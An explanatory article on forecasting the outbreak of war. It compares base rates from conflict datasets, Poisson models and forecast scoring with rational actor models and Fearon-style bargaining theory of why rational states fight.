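# Rational actor models versus base rates in predicting the outbreak of war

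## How often wars begin and how forecasts of them are scored

Forecasting the outbreak of war means estimating the probability that a new war will start within a stated period, either between named parties or anywhere in the world. Forecasters call the start of a war its onset, to distinguish it from the continuation or escalation of a war already under way. Two common ways to judge whether an onset is coming are to ask what a rational government would do and to ask how often similar circumstances have led to war before. The two methods can produce very different forecasts for the same crisis. The choice between them now also matters for AI systems that forecast war, and for scenarios of AI risk in which states behave as rational strategists.

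Someone who asks what a rational government would do is using a rational actor model. Such a model treats a state as one decision-maker that picks the option with the best expected result, given its goals and its information. The usual measure of "best" is expected utility: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. Suppose a government values winning a disputed province at 100 and losing a war over it at −80, and expects the fighting to cost 30 either way. If it gives itself a 60% chance of victory, attacking is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 − 30 = −2, slightly worse than leaving things alone (0), so the prediction is peace. At a 70% chance attacking is worth 16, and the prediction is war. An outside observer might see no difference at all between those two governments. The forecaster therefore has to guess at the inputs too, and in practice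 much of the forecast comes from those guesses. (Why two rational governments would fight at all, when a settlement would save both of them the cost, is a puzzle with a theory of its own.)

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. If 3 of 100 past border crises led to war, the base rate of war for border crises is 3%. Forecasters can use a base rate without a theory of anyone's motives, but they must decide which past cases resemble the present one and count all of them, including the crises that did not lead to war and that few people remember.

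### What the datasets count as a war

Most published base rates come from two bodies of data, which set very different thresholds. Correlates of War, which the political scientist J. David Singer founded at the University of Michigan in 1963, uses the higher one. Sarkees (2023), in *Inter-state Wars (Version 4.0)*, defines a war as sustained combat between organised armed forces that kills at least 1,000 combatants within twelve months. Both sides must be capable of "effective resistance", which excludes massacres. A state counts as a participant if it commits 1,000 troops or suffers 100 battle deaths. A war doesn't have to be declared, and its start date is the day sustained combat began. For work on pairs of states (dyads), Correlates of War's *COW War Data, 1816–2007* describes a separate file that dates each pair's war from the first battle between the two armies.

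The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), in Sweden, uses a much lower threshold. Pettersson (2026), in *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook*, defines an armed conflict as the use of force over government or territory, with a state on at least one side, that causes 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. UCDP reserves the word "war" for conflicts with 1,000 such deaths in the year. Because deaths are counted by calendar year, fighting that kills 30 people between November and February may not reach 25 in either year and so may not count as a conflict, although the same 30 deaths between June and September would. The threshold can also make a conflict's start date ambiguous. The first battle deaths in the conflict over Eritrea came in September 1961, but the fighting did not reach 25 deaths in a year until three years later, so UCDP records two start dates and a researcher has to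 pick one.

Deciding when a resumed conflict counts as a new onset causes more trouble than setting a death threshold. PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, which builds the conflict data jointly with Uppsala, conceded in *Onset and Duration of Intrastate Conflict* that its earlier releases had caused confusion because they had no authoritative definition of onset. UCDP now publishes several definitions. In *UCDP Onset Dataset Codebook*, Öberg, Dale and Yilmaz (2024) code an onset when a conflict is new, or when an old one resumes after more than 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20 quiet years, and they let the user choose the gap. If two states fought over a border in 2020 and again in 2025, with 40 deaths each time, the second clash would be an onset under the one-, two- and three-year rules but not under the longer ones. Correlates of War would list neither clash. One version of the UCDP file also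 treats a country already in an interstate conflict as not at risk of another, so a state at war with one neighbour cannot register a new onset against a second.

### The rates

The most commonly quoted figure for interstate wars with at least 1,000 deaths comes from *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019), which counted 95 of them in the Correlates of War data from 1823 to 2003. That is one new war every 1.91 years on average, or roughly 0.5 a year. Civil wars were about three times as common over the same period, or about 1.5 a year.

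Rates per pair of states are far smaller. The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs. If one new interstate war begins every two years, the average pair has about a 1 in 37,000 chance of starting one in a given year. The true figure is somewhat higher because large wars bring in several pairs at once. Researchers measure such rates per dyad-year, which is one pair observed for one year, and rates of civil conflict per country-year. *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) used UCDP data for 2000 to 2009, with 40 onsets in 1,310 country-years, or about 3%.

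| What begins | Unit | Approximate rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate war (1,000 deaths) | whole world | 0.5 |
| Interstate war (1,000 deaths) | one average pair of states | 1 in 37,000 |
| Civil war | whole world | 1.5 |
| Civil conflict (UCDP data) | one country | 3 in 100 |

Recent headline figures are much higher than these, partly because they include smaller conflicts and conflicts that began in earlier years. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a release on the data for 2025, the number of active interstate conflicts doubled two years running, from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most since the series began in 1946. States took part in 65 conflicts of all kinds in 2025, 13 of them wars. At least four of the eight interstate conflicts were not active the year before. But the eight include clashes such as the one PRIO lists between Thailand and Cambodia, which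 enter the data at 25 deaths, while the rate of 0.5 onsets a year refers to wars with 1,000. At that rate, four or more onsets in one year should happen about once in 570 years, so comparing the two figures could greatly exaggerate the change. The world may have become more dangerous, since eight is a record under UCDP's unchanged rule, but the comparison with 0.5 cannot show by how much.

### From a count to a probability

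A rate of 0.5 wars a year does not mean a 50% chance of a war this year, because some years bring two or three. The standard way to convert a rate into a probability is the Poisson process, a model in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate. Divide the year into many short periods, n of them, each with the same small probability p of a new war. The chance that every period passes quietly is (1 − p)ⁿ. As the periods get shorter and more numerous, with the average np held at λ (the yearly rate), that product approaches e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718. So

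P(at least one new war in a year) = 1 − e^(−λ),

and at λ = 0.5 this is 1 − e^(−0.5), about 39%. The general formula for exactly k wars is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!, which gives a 30% chance of exactly one and 9% for two or more. For a period of t years, λt replaces λ: the chance of a new interstate war somewhere is about 12% over three months and 92% over five years.

People tend to misjudge how a yearly risk compounds. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, uses nuclear war as an example. If the risk is 1% a year and independent from year to year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is 63.4%. Someone who mistakenly adds the yearly risks gets 100%, and someone who averages them gets 1%.

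A constant rate also means that a war is never overdue, which many people find hard to accept. After ten years without a new war, the chance that one begins in the eleventh year is still 39%.

### Whether the rate is constant

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson tested this idea during the Second World War. In *The Distribution of Wars in Time* (1944), he took a list of wars compiled by the scholar Quincy Wright, which covered civil and colonial wars as well as international ones, and counted how many began in each year from 1500 to 1931. He found 299 outbreaks in 432 years, or 0.69 a year, and compared the yearly counts with the Poisson formula.

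| Wars begun in the year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years observed | 223 | 142 | 48 | 15 | 4 |
| Years expected under Poisson | 216.2 | 149.7 | 51.8 | 12.0 | 2.1 |

Chance alone would produce deviations at least this large about 30% of the time. Richardson compared outbreaks of war to deaths from horse kicks and the emission of alpha particles, and suggested that many occasions for war arise every year, each with a small probability of leading to one.

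Richardson then regrouped the years into longer blocks, a step that popular retellings often leave out. The fit held for blocks of three years but failed for blocks of 9, 27 and 54. Among the 54-year blocks, the quietest (1716 to 1769) had 16 outbreaks and the busiest (1824 to 1877) had 54. Yet the two halves of the whole period had 143 and 156, so he saw no steady drift towards more wars or fewer. The rate seems to vary over generations, and counting by single years hides this. Richardson compared it to mincing meat until the fat and the lean no longer show. The variation makes a large difference to a forecast, because 16 wars in 54 years imply a 26% chance of at least one new war in any year, while 54 wars imply 63%.

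Richardson also split the largest wars into parts to make the wars he counted less unequal in size. The First World War became five wars, and 1914 is one of the four years in the table with four outbreaks, though those outbreaks were hardly independent.

Clauset repeated the exercise with modern methods on the 95 interstate wars and could not reject a constant rate. The test gave p = 0.13, narrowly above the 0.1 cut-off that Clauset and two co-authors had proposed in 2009 for similar tests of power laws. Only five large wars, those with more than about 26,600 battle deaths, began between 1940 and 2003. That is one every 12.8 years, compared with one every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939. A stretch at least this quiet occurred in 62% of Clauset's simulations, which assume no underlying change. Many scholars call these postwar decades the "long peace" and think that something fundamental changed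 after 1945, but the calm would have to last about another hundred years before it could be statistically distinguished from chance.

That last figure implies that a test on 95 wars has little power to detect a real change, since even another century of peace would barely register. Failing to find a change is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. Clauset accepts a version of this point, that the data can exclude a dramatic change in the process but not a smaller one. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller made a similar calculation for the very largest conflicts. The Mershon Center's *An End to War?* reports his count of about two "systemic" wars a century, or 2% a year, and his conclusion that 150 years without one would be needed to establish a trend. At 2% a year, the probability of 70 years without such a war is 0.98⁷⁰, or about 24%, and it falls below 5% only after roughly 150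 years.

Several studies do find change, though most of them look at how deadly wars are rather than how often they start. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) modelled the whole distribution of battle deaths and found that 1950 was the most likely point of a shift for the better. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) finds changes around 1910 and 1950, with others in the 1830s and 1994. In contrast, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) finds that conflicts with more than 25,000 casualties fit a constant rate from 1500 to 2015. Wars could have become less deadly while starting just as often, so a forecaster of onsets can accept the first two results and keep the rate at 0.5.

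Braumoeller's work on the start of conflicts is a more direct challenge. Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) quotes a passage from his book *Only the Dead* saying that, outside the World Wars, the median rate of conflict initiation quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then abruptly fell by more than half. A critical review at PRIO disputes other parts of the book but finds it fairly convincing that initiation has not declined steadily since 1816. Braumoeller's measure includes minor uses of force, and the psychologist Steven Pinker objected in National Geographic that it lumps trivial shots together with wars that kill large numbers of people. It is quite possible that skirmishes became more frequent while full wars kept starting at the same rate.

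The disagreement is partly about what to divide the number of wars by. Fifty states form 1,225 pairs, and 193 states form 18,528. If one war begins every two years on average throughout, the rate per pair falls by a factor of 15 just because there are more states. Clauset warns against reading that fall as a trend towards peace, since wars are neither independent nor equally likely across pairs. His advice is sound for the history of war as a whole, but a forecaster considering a particular pair still needs a rate per pair, and a better one than the average.

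### One crisis, three base rates

A constant rate for the world is compatible with enormous differences between pairs of states. Rare events from many independent sources add up to something close to a Poisson process even when some sources are thousands of times likelier than others. So it would be a mistake to argue from Richardson's table that individual wars are unpredictable. (*Predictions of War Duration* (2025) draws that kind of conclusion about how long wars last, on the ground that nobody can predict random events.)

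Two states' risk of conflict differs from the average partly because of their history. In *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval*, Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023) measured 2,369 gaps between the end of one conflict and the start of the next between the same two states, from 1816 to 2014. If each pair faced the same constant risk, the gaps would follow an exponential curve. A power law, with many short gaps and a few very long ones, fits much better over a range from 250 days to about 55 years. The data include threats and displays of force as well as wars. A mixture of calm and quarrelsome pairs could produce a similar curve, but Okamoto and colleagues argue from the lack of correlation between successive gaps that the same law applies to every pair. Under either explanation, a pair that clashed recently is more likely to clash again.

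Suppose two states have fought before and one has just moved a large force up to the border. The estimated chance of war between them within a year depends on the reference class. Among all pairs of states it is 1 in 37,000, or 0.003%. No agreed figures exist for the narrower classes, so the following ones are invented to show the arithmetic. If the world has 100 pairs of rivals and four out of five new interstate wars begin between them, that makes 0.4 wars a year among 100 pairs, or 0.4% for each. If about once a year, across all these pairs, one rival masses troops on the other's border, and one build-up in five ends in war, the base rate for rivals with a build-up is 20%.

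The crisis belongs to all three classes, and the estimates differ by a factor of about 7,000. This is the reference-class problem, and statistics alone does not solve it. Narrower classes resemble the case more closely but contain fewer cases. If the record held ten such build-ups and two of them ended in war, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 56%. The narrow class also requires more judgement. Somebody has to decide how many troops count as massed and find the build-ups that did not lead to war, which histories cover much less than those that preceded an invasion. If the list missed half of the build-ups without a war, the estimated rate would rise from 20% to 33%.

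### Adding evidence to a base rate

Forecasters do not have to jump straight to the narrowest class. They can start from a broader one and adjust, and as Tetlock and colleagues note, the base rate is in practice the usual starting belief. Bayes' rule says how far to move. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 1% is 1 to 99:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more often a sign appears before war than when no war follows. If a certain kind of mobilisation precedes half of all wars and occurs in 1% of comparable periods that stay peaceful, the ratio is 50. If the probability of war was 1% before the mobilisation, the new odds are 50 to 99, a probability of 50/149 or about 34%. Even after such a strong sign, peace is still about twice as likely as war. If the starting probability is instead the all-pairs rate of 1 in 37,000, the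 same sign raises it to little more than 0.1%.

Narrowing the reference class to cases that show a sign is equivalent to starting with the wider class and updating on that sign. In the invented example, moving from rivals (0.4%) to rivals with troops massed (20%) multiplies the odds by about 62, so 62 is the likelihood ratio of the build-up. A forecaster who starts at 20% because of the troops and then raises the figure again because of the troops has counted them twice. Double-counting is less obvious when the signs are different but related. Field hospitals, blood supplies and fuel convoys may all follow from one order, but multiplying their separate likelihood ratios treats them as independent evidence.

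A rational actor model can also help someone who begins with base rates to estimate a likelihood ratio, which requires asking how probable the sign would be if the government meant to attack and how probable if it were bluffing. A government that wants its bluff to work will make the build-up look real. Visible, cheap preparations may therefore have a ratio not far above 1, while expensive preparations that the government tries to hide may have a high one. The base rate limits how much this reasoning about motives can change the forecast.

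### Scoring the forecasts

Nobody can call a forecast of 34% right or wrong on the strength of one outcome. The common measure for a set of them is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with war as 1 and no war as 0. The 34% forecast scores 0.44 if war comes and 0.12 if it does not. Lower is better, and a permanent 50% always earns 0.25. (Some tournaments add the squared gaps for both possible outcomes, which doubles every figure.) The score rewards honesty. If the true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

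(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q. The second term is the part that no forecaster can remove.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, war follows on about one in ten of the occasions when they said 10%. Calibration is easy to achieve and of little use by itself. A person who answers 3% for every country in every year will be well calibrated on civil conflict but will never identify where the next one is. Forecasts also need discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the cases where conflict begins. Researchers often measure this with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen case with an onset received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

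Many users want an alarm rather than a probability, which requires choosing a probability threshold above which the alarm sounds. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real onsets for which the alarm sounds. Specificity is the share of cases without an onset in which it does not sound. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

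These can be applied to real figures from Ward and colleagues, who tested a much-cited 2003 model of civil war by James Fearon and David Laitin. Fearon and Laitin had built the model from traits such as income, population and terrain to explain wars, and had not offered it as a forecasting tool. Ward and colleagues fixed each country's risk at its 1999 level and let it accumulate over the next ten years. This tested the model out of sample, meaning on cases that weren't used to build it. The counts below are theirs, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

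| Alarm threshold | Onsets caught (of 40) | False alarms (of 1,270) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 100% | 5% | 0.10 |
| 30% | 2 | 29 | 6% | 5% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 15 | 245 | 6% | 38% | 0.10 |
| 5% | 24 | 495 | 5% | 60% | 0.09 |

Lowering the threshold catches more wars but adds hundreds of false alarms, and F1 hardly changes. A model that raises two alarms in a decade, both correct, scores 0.10, the same as one that raises 260 alarms, 15 of them correct. A foreign ministry would find the two very different to use.

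The Brier score for the same forecasts was 0.03, about what a constant forecast of 3% for every country would have scored (0.03 × 0.97 = 0.029). Both are far better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast for every country would score, because onsets are rare. For rare events, a Brier score is informative only when compared with the score of the base rate. The AUC of 0.65 shows that the model ranked countries somewhat better than chance. It was poorly calibrated, with about 81 onsets predicted and 40 observed, partly because Ward and colleagues compared a probability that had built up over several years with what happened in a single year.

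### Why rarity misleads

Accuracy, the share of all forecasts that are correct, is nearly useless for scoring forecasts of war. In the data of Ward and colleagues, a forecaster who always predicted "no onset" would have been right in 97% of cases, compared with 79% for the model at the 10% threshold. If war breaks out in 1 case out of 1,000, a forecaster who never predicts war is 99.9% accurate but misses every war, which is a recall of zero.

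Even with high sensitivity and specificity, a warning system for a rare event can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system has 95% of both, which would be a remarkable achievement, and is applied to 100,000 cases at the same rate of 1 in 1,000. War follows in 100 cases, and the system catches 95 of them. It also sounds a false alarm in 5% of the 99,900 peaceful cases, or 4,995 times. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms are right, a precision of 1.9%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since the likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19 turns prior odds of 1 to 999 into 19 to 999. For half of its alarms to be right at the same sensitivity, the system could sound a false alarm in only about one of every 1,050 peaceful cases.

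An alarm that is wrong 98 times in 100 can still be useful. It raises the estimated probability of war from 0.1% to 1.9%. If a response reliably prevented the war, responding to every alarm would be worthwhile whenever a war cost more than about 54 times as much as the response. Extra satellite passes or a telephone call between defence ministers easily meet that standard. Mobilising an army probably does not, and it may also make the other side feel threatened.

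## Why rational states fight: the bargaining theory of war

A simple comparison between attacking and leaving things alone ignores what the other side might offer. If attacking a neighbour is worth 16 to a government, the neighbour could hand over a slice of the disputed province worth 17 and save both of them the fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) made the failure to reach such a deal the central puzzle about war. (Fearon also co-wrote the civil war model that Ward and colleagues tested.) Both governments know in advance that a war would do them some damage, so they should prefer to agree on its likely result without fighting, and a rationalist explanation has to identify what stops them.

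Most formal work on war now starts by asking why rational states fight. According to Lake and Wan's *Paradigm Shift* (2025), scholars used to consider a war explained once they had found a motive for it, such as Hitler's desire for territory in the east. But many states have conflicting interests and very few of them fight, so a motive is at most part of an explanation.

### The bargaining range

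Suppose states A and B dispute a territory with a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting costs them cA and cB, measured on the same scale as the territory. War is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A will accept any peaceful share x of at least p − cA. B keeps 1 − x, so it will accept any x up to p + cB. Both sides prefer every division between

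p − cA and p + cB

to a war. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is cA + cB, the total cost of fighting.

With p = 0.6, cA = 0.1 and cB = 0.15, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B. The total is 0.75, while the whole territory is worth 1, so staying at peace gives them another 0.25 to share. Any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 of the territory leaves both better off than war.

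The costs in this calculation are relative to the stakes. A cost of 0.1 means a tenth of what the territory is worth to A, so a government that cares intensely about an issue can have a low cost even if it expects heavy casualties. An outside analyst who counts only soldiers lost and money spent may badly misjudge cA.

If A grows stronger and p rises to 0.7, the range moves to between 0.6 and 0.85 but stays just as wide. Lake and Wan conclude that power affects who gets the better deal but not the probability of war. A state can also be deeply dissatisfied without a war following. At the original p, war is worth 0.5 to A, so if A holds only 0.3 of the territory, it would rather fight than accept that, but B would rather give up more land than fight. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's *The War Trap* (1981), an influential formal version of the older approach, compared the value of war with the value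 of peace but did not allow for such a concession.

Fearon's result requires three assumptions besides positive costs of war. First, the states know that there is some true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. Second, neither state prefers a gamble to a certain share of the same average value. Third, the states can divide the issue finely enough to reach a split they both prefer to war, or can make up the difference with money or concessions on other issues.

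### Private information

Governments may disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its own chance at 60% and B puts its own at 70%. A will not take less than 0.5, and B, which thinks A has only a 30% chance, will not give up more than 0.45. The bargaining range disappears whenever the sum of the two estimates exceeds 1 by more than the total cost of war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin with such a disagreement. Fearon thinks this explanation is incomplete, because two fully rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate. If their estimates differ, each must know something the other does not, and both could gain by sharing what they know.

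States often can't settle a disagreement about who would win a war by sharing what they know, because each has reasons to mislead the other. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced this improvement, and if Japan had explained its plan of attack, the plan might have stopped working.

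States can also fight when they agree about their relative strength. Suppose A does not know how much a war would cost B. A thinks there is a 30% chance the cost is 0.05 and a 70% chance it is 0.25. As before, p = 0.6 and cA = 0.1. B accepts any demand up to 0.6 plus its own cost, so A has two sensible options.

| A's demand | If B's cost is 0.05 (30%) | If B's cost is 0.25 (70%) | Expected value to A |
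|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | B accepts, A gets 0.65 | B accepts, A gets 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.85 | War, worth 0.5 to A | B accepts, A gets 0.85 | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.745 |

If A is rational, it demands 0.85 and accepts a 30% risk of war. Even if war follows, A made no error of reasoning, because it knew the risk when it made the demand.

The best forecast for an observer who knows only what A knows is 30%. Its expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and thinking more about A's interests will not lower it. Someone who had read B's internal assessment of its costs could forecast 0% or 100%.

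If B would lose little by fighting, it would like to warn A, but a B that would lose a lot would issue the same warning in the hope of a smaller demand, so A ignores the warning. Fearon proves that talk with no consequences for the speaker leaves the risk of war in this game unchanged, as long as A does not choose its demand at random. To be believed, B has to do something that a state unwilling to fight would avoid, such as mobilising troops or making a public commitment that its leaders would find painful to abandon. These signals are informative because they are risky, so they can themselves make war more likely.

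On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier. The German chancellor misled other governments by concealing how firmly he backed Austria, partly to avoid looking like the aggressor, and the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

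### Commitment problems

Two states can agree about each other's strength and resolve and still fight if one cannot credibly promise to keep a deal. No authority enforces agreements between states, so a settlement lasts only while both prefer it to the alternatives. The most important case is the preventive attack, in which a declining state fights now because it expects a worse bargain later.

Suppose A is rising. It would win a war today with probability p and a later war with probability p + Δ, where Δ is the expected shift in power. Suppose also that both sides care mainly about the long run, so a concession that lasts only until the shift counts for little. If B attacks now, it gets 1 − p − cB. If it waits, A will be able to get p + Δ − cA by fighting and will insist on at least that much, so B can keep at most 1 − (p + Δ) + cA. B does better by attacking now if

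1 − p − cB > 1 − p − Δ + cA,

which simplifies to

Δ > cA + cB.

A declining state attacks when the expected shift in power exceeds the total costs of war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) derives a nearly equivalent condition for states that bargain over many rounds.

In the running example, the total cost of war is 0.25 and B gets 0.25 by fighting today. B waits if A's chance of victory will rise from 0.6 to 0.8, because B can still hope to keep 0.3. B attacks if A's chance will rise to 0.9, because B could then keep at most 0.2. This assumes that A will later settle for its minimum, which is the best case for B. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes the demands and keeps all the savings from peace, so a smaller shift can be enough to make B attack.

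B does not have to fear a future invasion for this argument to work. It fears the peace it will have to accept. A would gladly promise never to press its advantage, since a war now would hurt A as well, but B has no reason to expect A to keep the promise. Fearon sees part of this logic in 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia could not credibly promise to remain restrained in the Balkans once it was stronger. He does not think this fear caused the war alone, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them much more willing to risk a war. (Some AI-risk scenarios apply the same condition to attacks on a rival's AI project.)

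An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem over a much shorter period. If A would win with probability 0.75 by attacking first but only 0.45 if B did, attacking is worth 0.65 to A and 0.40 to B. These values add up to 1.05, so no division of the territory can satisfy both. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often so large, since the European powers of 1914 had lived at peace with the same weapons before the crisis. He thinks it more often narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept and makes other problems harder to solve. Ceding territory can also shift power. Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

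Powell adds that the simple bargaining range leaves out the costs of peace. A state that can deter its rival forever may still decide that one war would cost less than permanent armament. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

Fearon's remaining cause is an indivisible issue, such as which of two princes should take a throne. He finds it less convincing than the others because states can usually compensate the loser. Powell argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. If A would win an indivisible prize in a war with probability 0.6, the two states could draw lots with the same odds and avoid the damage of a war. They don't because the loser of the draw could refuse to accept the result.

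### Why a costly war can still be likely

Bargaining theory implies that a rational government may start a war even when the war would be ruinous for its country. High costs guarantee that a deal exists which both sides would prefer to war. Whether they reach it depends on what each knows about the other and on whether they can trust each other to keep it, and an estimate of the costs does not provide that information. People nevertheless often infer from high costs that a rational government will not start a war, as many analysts did about Vladimir Putin before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

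Higher costs can make war less likely. In the private information example, A would make the safe demand if war cost it more than about 0.42 instead of 0.1. Higher total costs also mean that it takes a larger shift in power to provoke a preventive attack. But a higher cost for B can make war more likely. Suppose B's cost is either 0.05 (again with a probability of 30%) or 0.10 (70%). The tougher demand is now 0.70, with an expected value of 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64. A can get 0.65 safely, so there is no war. If the higher of B's possible costs rises to 0.25, A has more to gain from testing whether B will give in. It makes the tougher demand, and the risk of war goes from zero to 30%.

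A forecaster who uses the theory therefore needs to assess both governments. They can correctly estimate all the losses a war would bring the attacker and still be wrong if the attacker expects the victim to yield or expects its own position to get much worse.

### War in the error term

*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) extends the argument about private information. (The error term is the part of an outcome that a statistical model's variables don't explain.) If A could tell that B would fight over a demand of 0.85, it would demand 0.65 instead. Any visible sign of B's resolve will change A's demand and so prevent the war that the sign would have predicted. War happens only when A cannot distinguish a B that will fight from one that will not, and outsiders usually know less than A. Gartzke compares this to financial markets, where prices already reflect what investors know and only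 surprises move them. He concludes that researchers may become good at predicting crises, but will do little better than chance at predicting which crises become wars.

By chance, Gartzke means roughly even odds, and this part of the argument does not hold up. In his model two states dispute $100, and each has a 50% chance of winning a war. War would cost A $20 and B an unknown amount. If every amount from $0 to $50 is equally likely, Gartzke has A demand $75, which B rejects half the time. But A would do better to demand $65. B accepts this 70% of the time, and A's expected payoff rises from $52.50 to $54.50. The risk of war falls to 30%. More generally, if B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C, Fearon's solution to this game implies a risk of

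(C − cA) / 2C,

which is always below one half and reaches zero once A's own cost is as high as C.

So the risk of war depends on A's costs and on how uncertain A is about B, and outsiders can sometimes estimate both. A also knows both and runs the risk anyway. Gartzke's argument explains why a forecaster cannot tell which three of ten similar crises will end in war, but the forecaster may still be able to distinguish crises with a 30% risk from crises with a 5% risk. Gartzke partly accepts this, since he expects pairs of states that communicate their resolve more credibly to fight less often.

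The historical record fits this weaker claim better than it fits even odds. *Revenge of the Experts* (Rao, 2026) reports rates from the International Crisis Behavior project, which records crises where leaders saw a serious threat, limited time to respond and a real possibility of fighting. Since 1945, 17% of these crises have become full-scale wars, and about another quarter have led to serious clashes. The combined rate varies greatly with the type of crisis.

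| Type of crisis, since 1945 | Serious clashes or full-scale war |
|---|---|
| Began with violence | 61% |
| Began with a nonviolent military move, such as mobilisation | 19% |
| Began with a verbal, political or economic act | 23% |
| Leaders saw an existential threat | 69% |
| Leaders saw a less grave threat | 37% |

These gaps are too large for escalation to be pure chance in every crisis. However, they reflect the risk of serious clashes as well as full-scale war, and a crisis that begins with violence is already partway to a serious clash. More surprisingly, crises that begin with troop movements escalate no more often than crises that begin with words. Gartzke's mechanism might explain this, since the other side can see the troops and adjust its position. Alternatively, states may mobilise openly mainly when they want to bargain.

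Senese and Vasquez, in *The Steps to War*, reach a similar result with disputes from 1816 to 2001. They find that the likelihood of war rises significantly when territorial disputes, alliances, rivalry and arms races occur together. Because these factors vary from case to case, they also help forecasters with a weakness that Fearon admitted in his theory. Private information and the lack of an enforcer are permanent features of international politics, so by themselves they cannot explain why one crisis ends in war and another does not.

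Investors have a financial reason to anticipate wars, but they have not been good at it. Chadefaux (2017), in *Market anticipations of conflict onsets*, used government bond yields to estimate the risk of war that investors perceived before conflicts between 1816 and 2007. Investors tended to underestimate the risk and react with surprise when fighting began, and they did not get better at this over 200 years. Surprise does not by itself show bad forecasting, because investors who correctly put the risk at 30% would still sell bonds when war broke out. Kapstein, Rexer and Rivera-Triviño (2023), in *Pricing Conflict Risk*, deny that price swings after violence show that markets misprice the risk. Chadefaux also suggests that wars may be less likely when people predict them. If governments use warnings to avoid wars, the wars that still happen will disproportionately be ones that few people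 expected.

Gartzke's conclusion depends most on whether private information is the main cause of war. A preventive war need not surprise anyone, because both sides can see the shift in power coming. Gartzke replies that such wars must be rare. If two states fight because they cannot trust each other's future promises, it is hard to see why they would stop before one collapsed, and the prospect of such a long war should deter both. He concedes that nobody knows what share of wars is preventive. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, believed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

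Powell's reading of the 1930s also counts against Gartzke. Britain made concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and fought once it was fairly confident that it could not accept what would satisfy him. If uncertainty had been the whole problem, learning more about Hitler should have made a settlement easier. In cases like this, the risk of war rises as the facts become clearer, so outsiders have a better chance of predicting the war.

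### Objections to the theory

A leader who enjoys risk may prefer a 50% chance of the whole territory to half of it for certain, and so reject every division the theory recommends. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that there have been many, with Hitler as a possible exception. Powell answers that even gamblers should prefer drawing lots to a war with the same odds, so the obstacle is again that states cannot commit to honoring the result. His logic is sound, but states do not settle borders by lottery, so for a forecaster a leader who likes risk is still more dangerous than one who does not.

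A more serious problem is that the people who choose war often do not bear its costs. Suppose A's leader bears none of them and expects personal benefits from victory that make war worth 0.2 more to the leader than the territory alone. In the running example, this leader will not accept less than 0.8 and B will not offer more than 0.75, so war follows even with complete information. Fearon left such cases out of his model but considered them very important in practice. Powell shows how they can arise when fighting improves a ruling faction's chances of staying in power. The faction would accept peace if its domestic rivals could credibly promise to share the gains after taking office, but they cannot. A forecaster can still apply the theory to these leaders by replacing the country's costs with the leader's own. If the two are very different, a calculation based on the national interest will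 give the wrong answer.

Lake and Wan regard doubts about the rationality of decision-makers as the major challenge to bargaining theory. Fearon himself gave some evidence for those doubts. If leaders updated their estimates rationally, an opponent's refusal to back down should sometimes persuade them that it is stronger than they thought. He knew of no clear case of this in an international crisis, although leaders often revise their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. He suggested that the limits of human reasoning may cause more disagreements about relative strength than secret information does.

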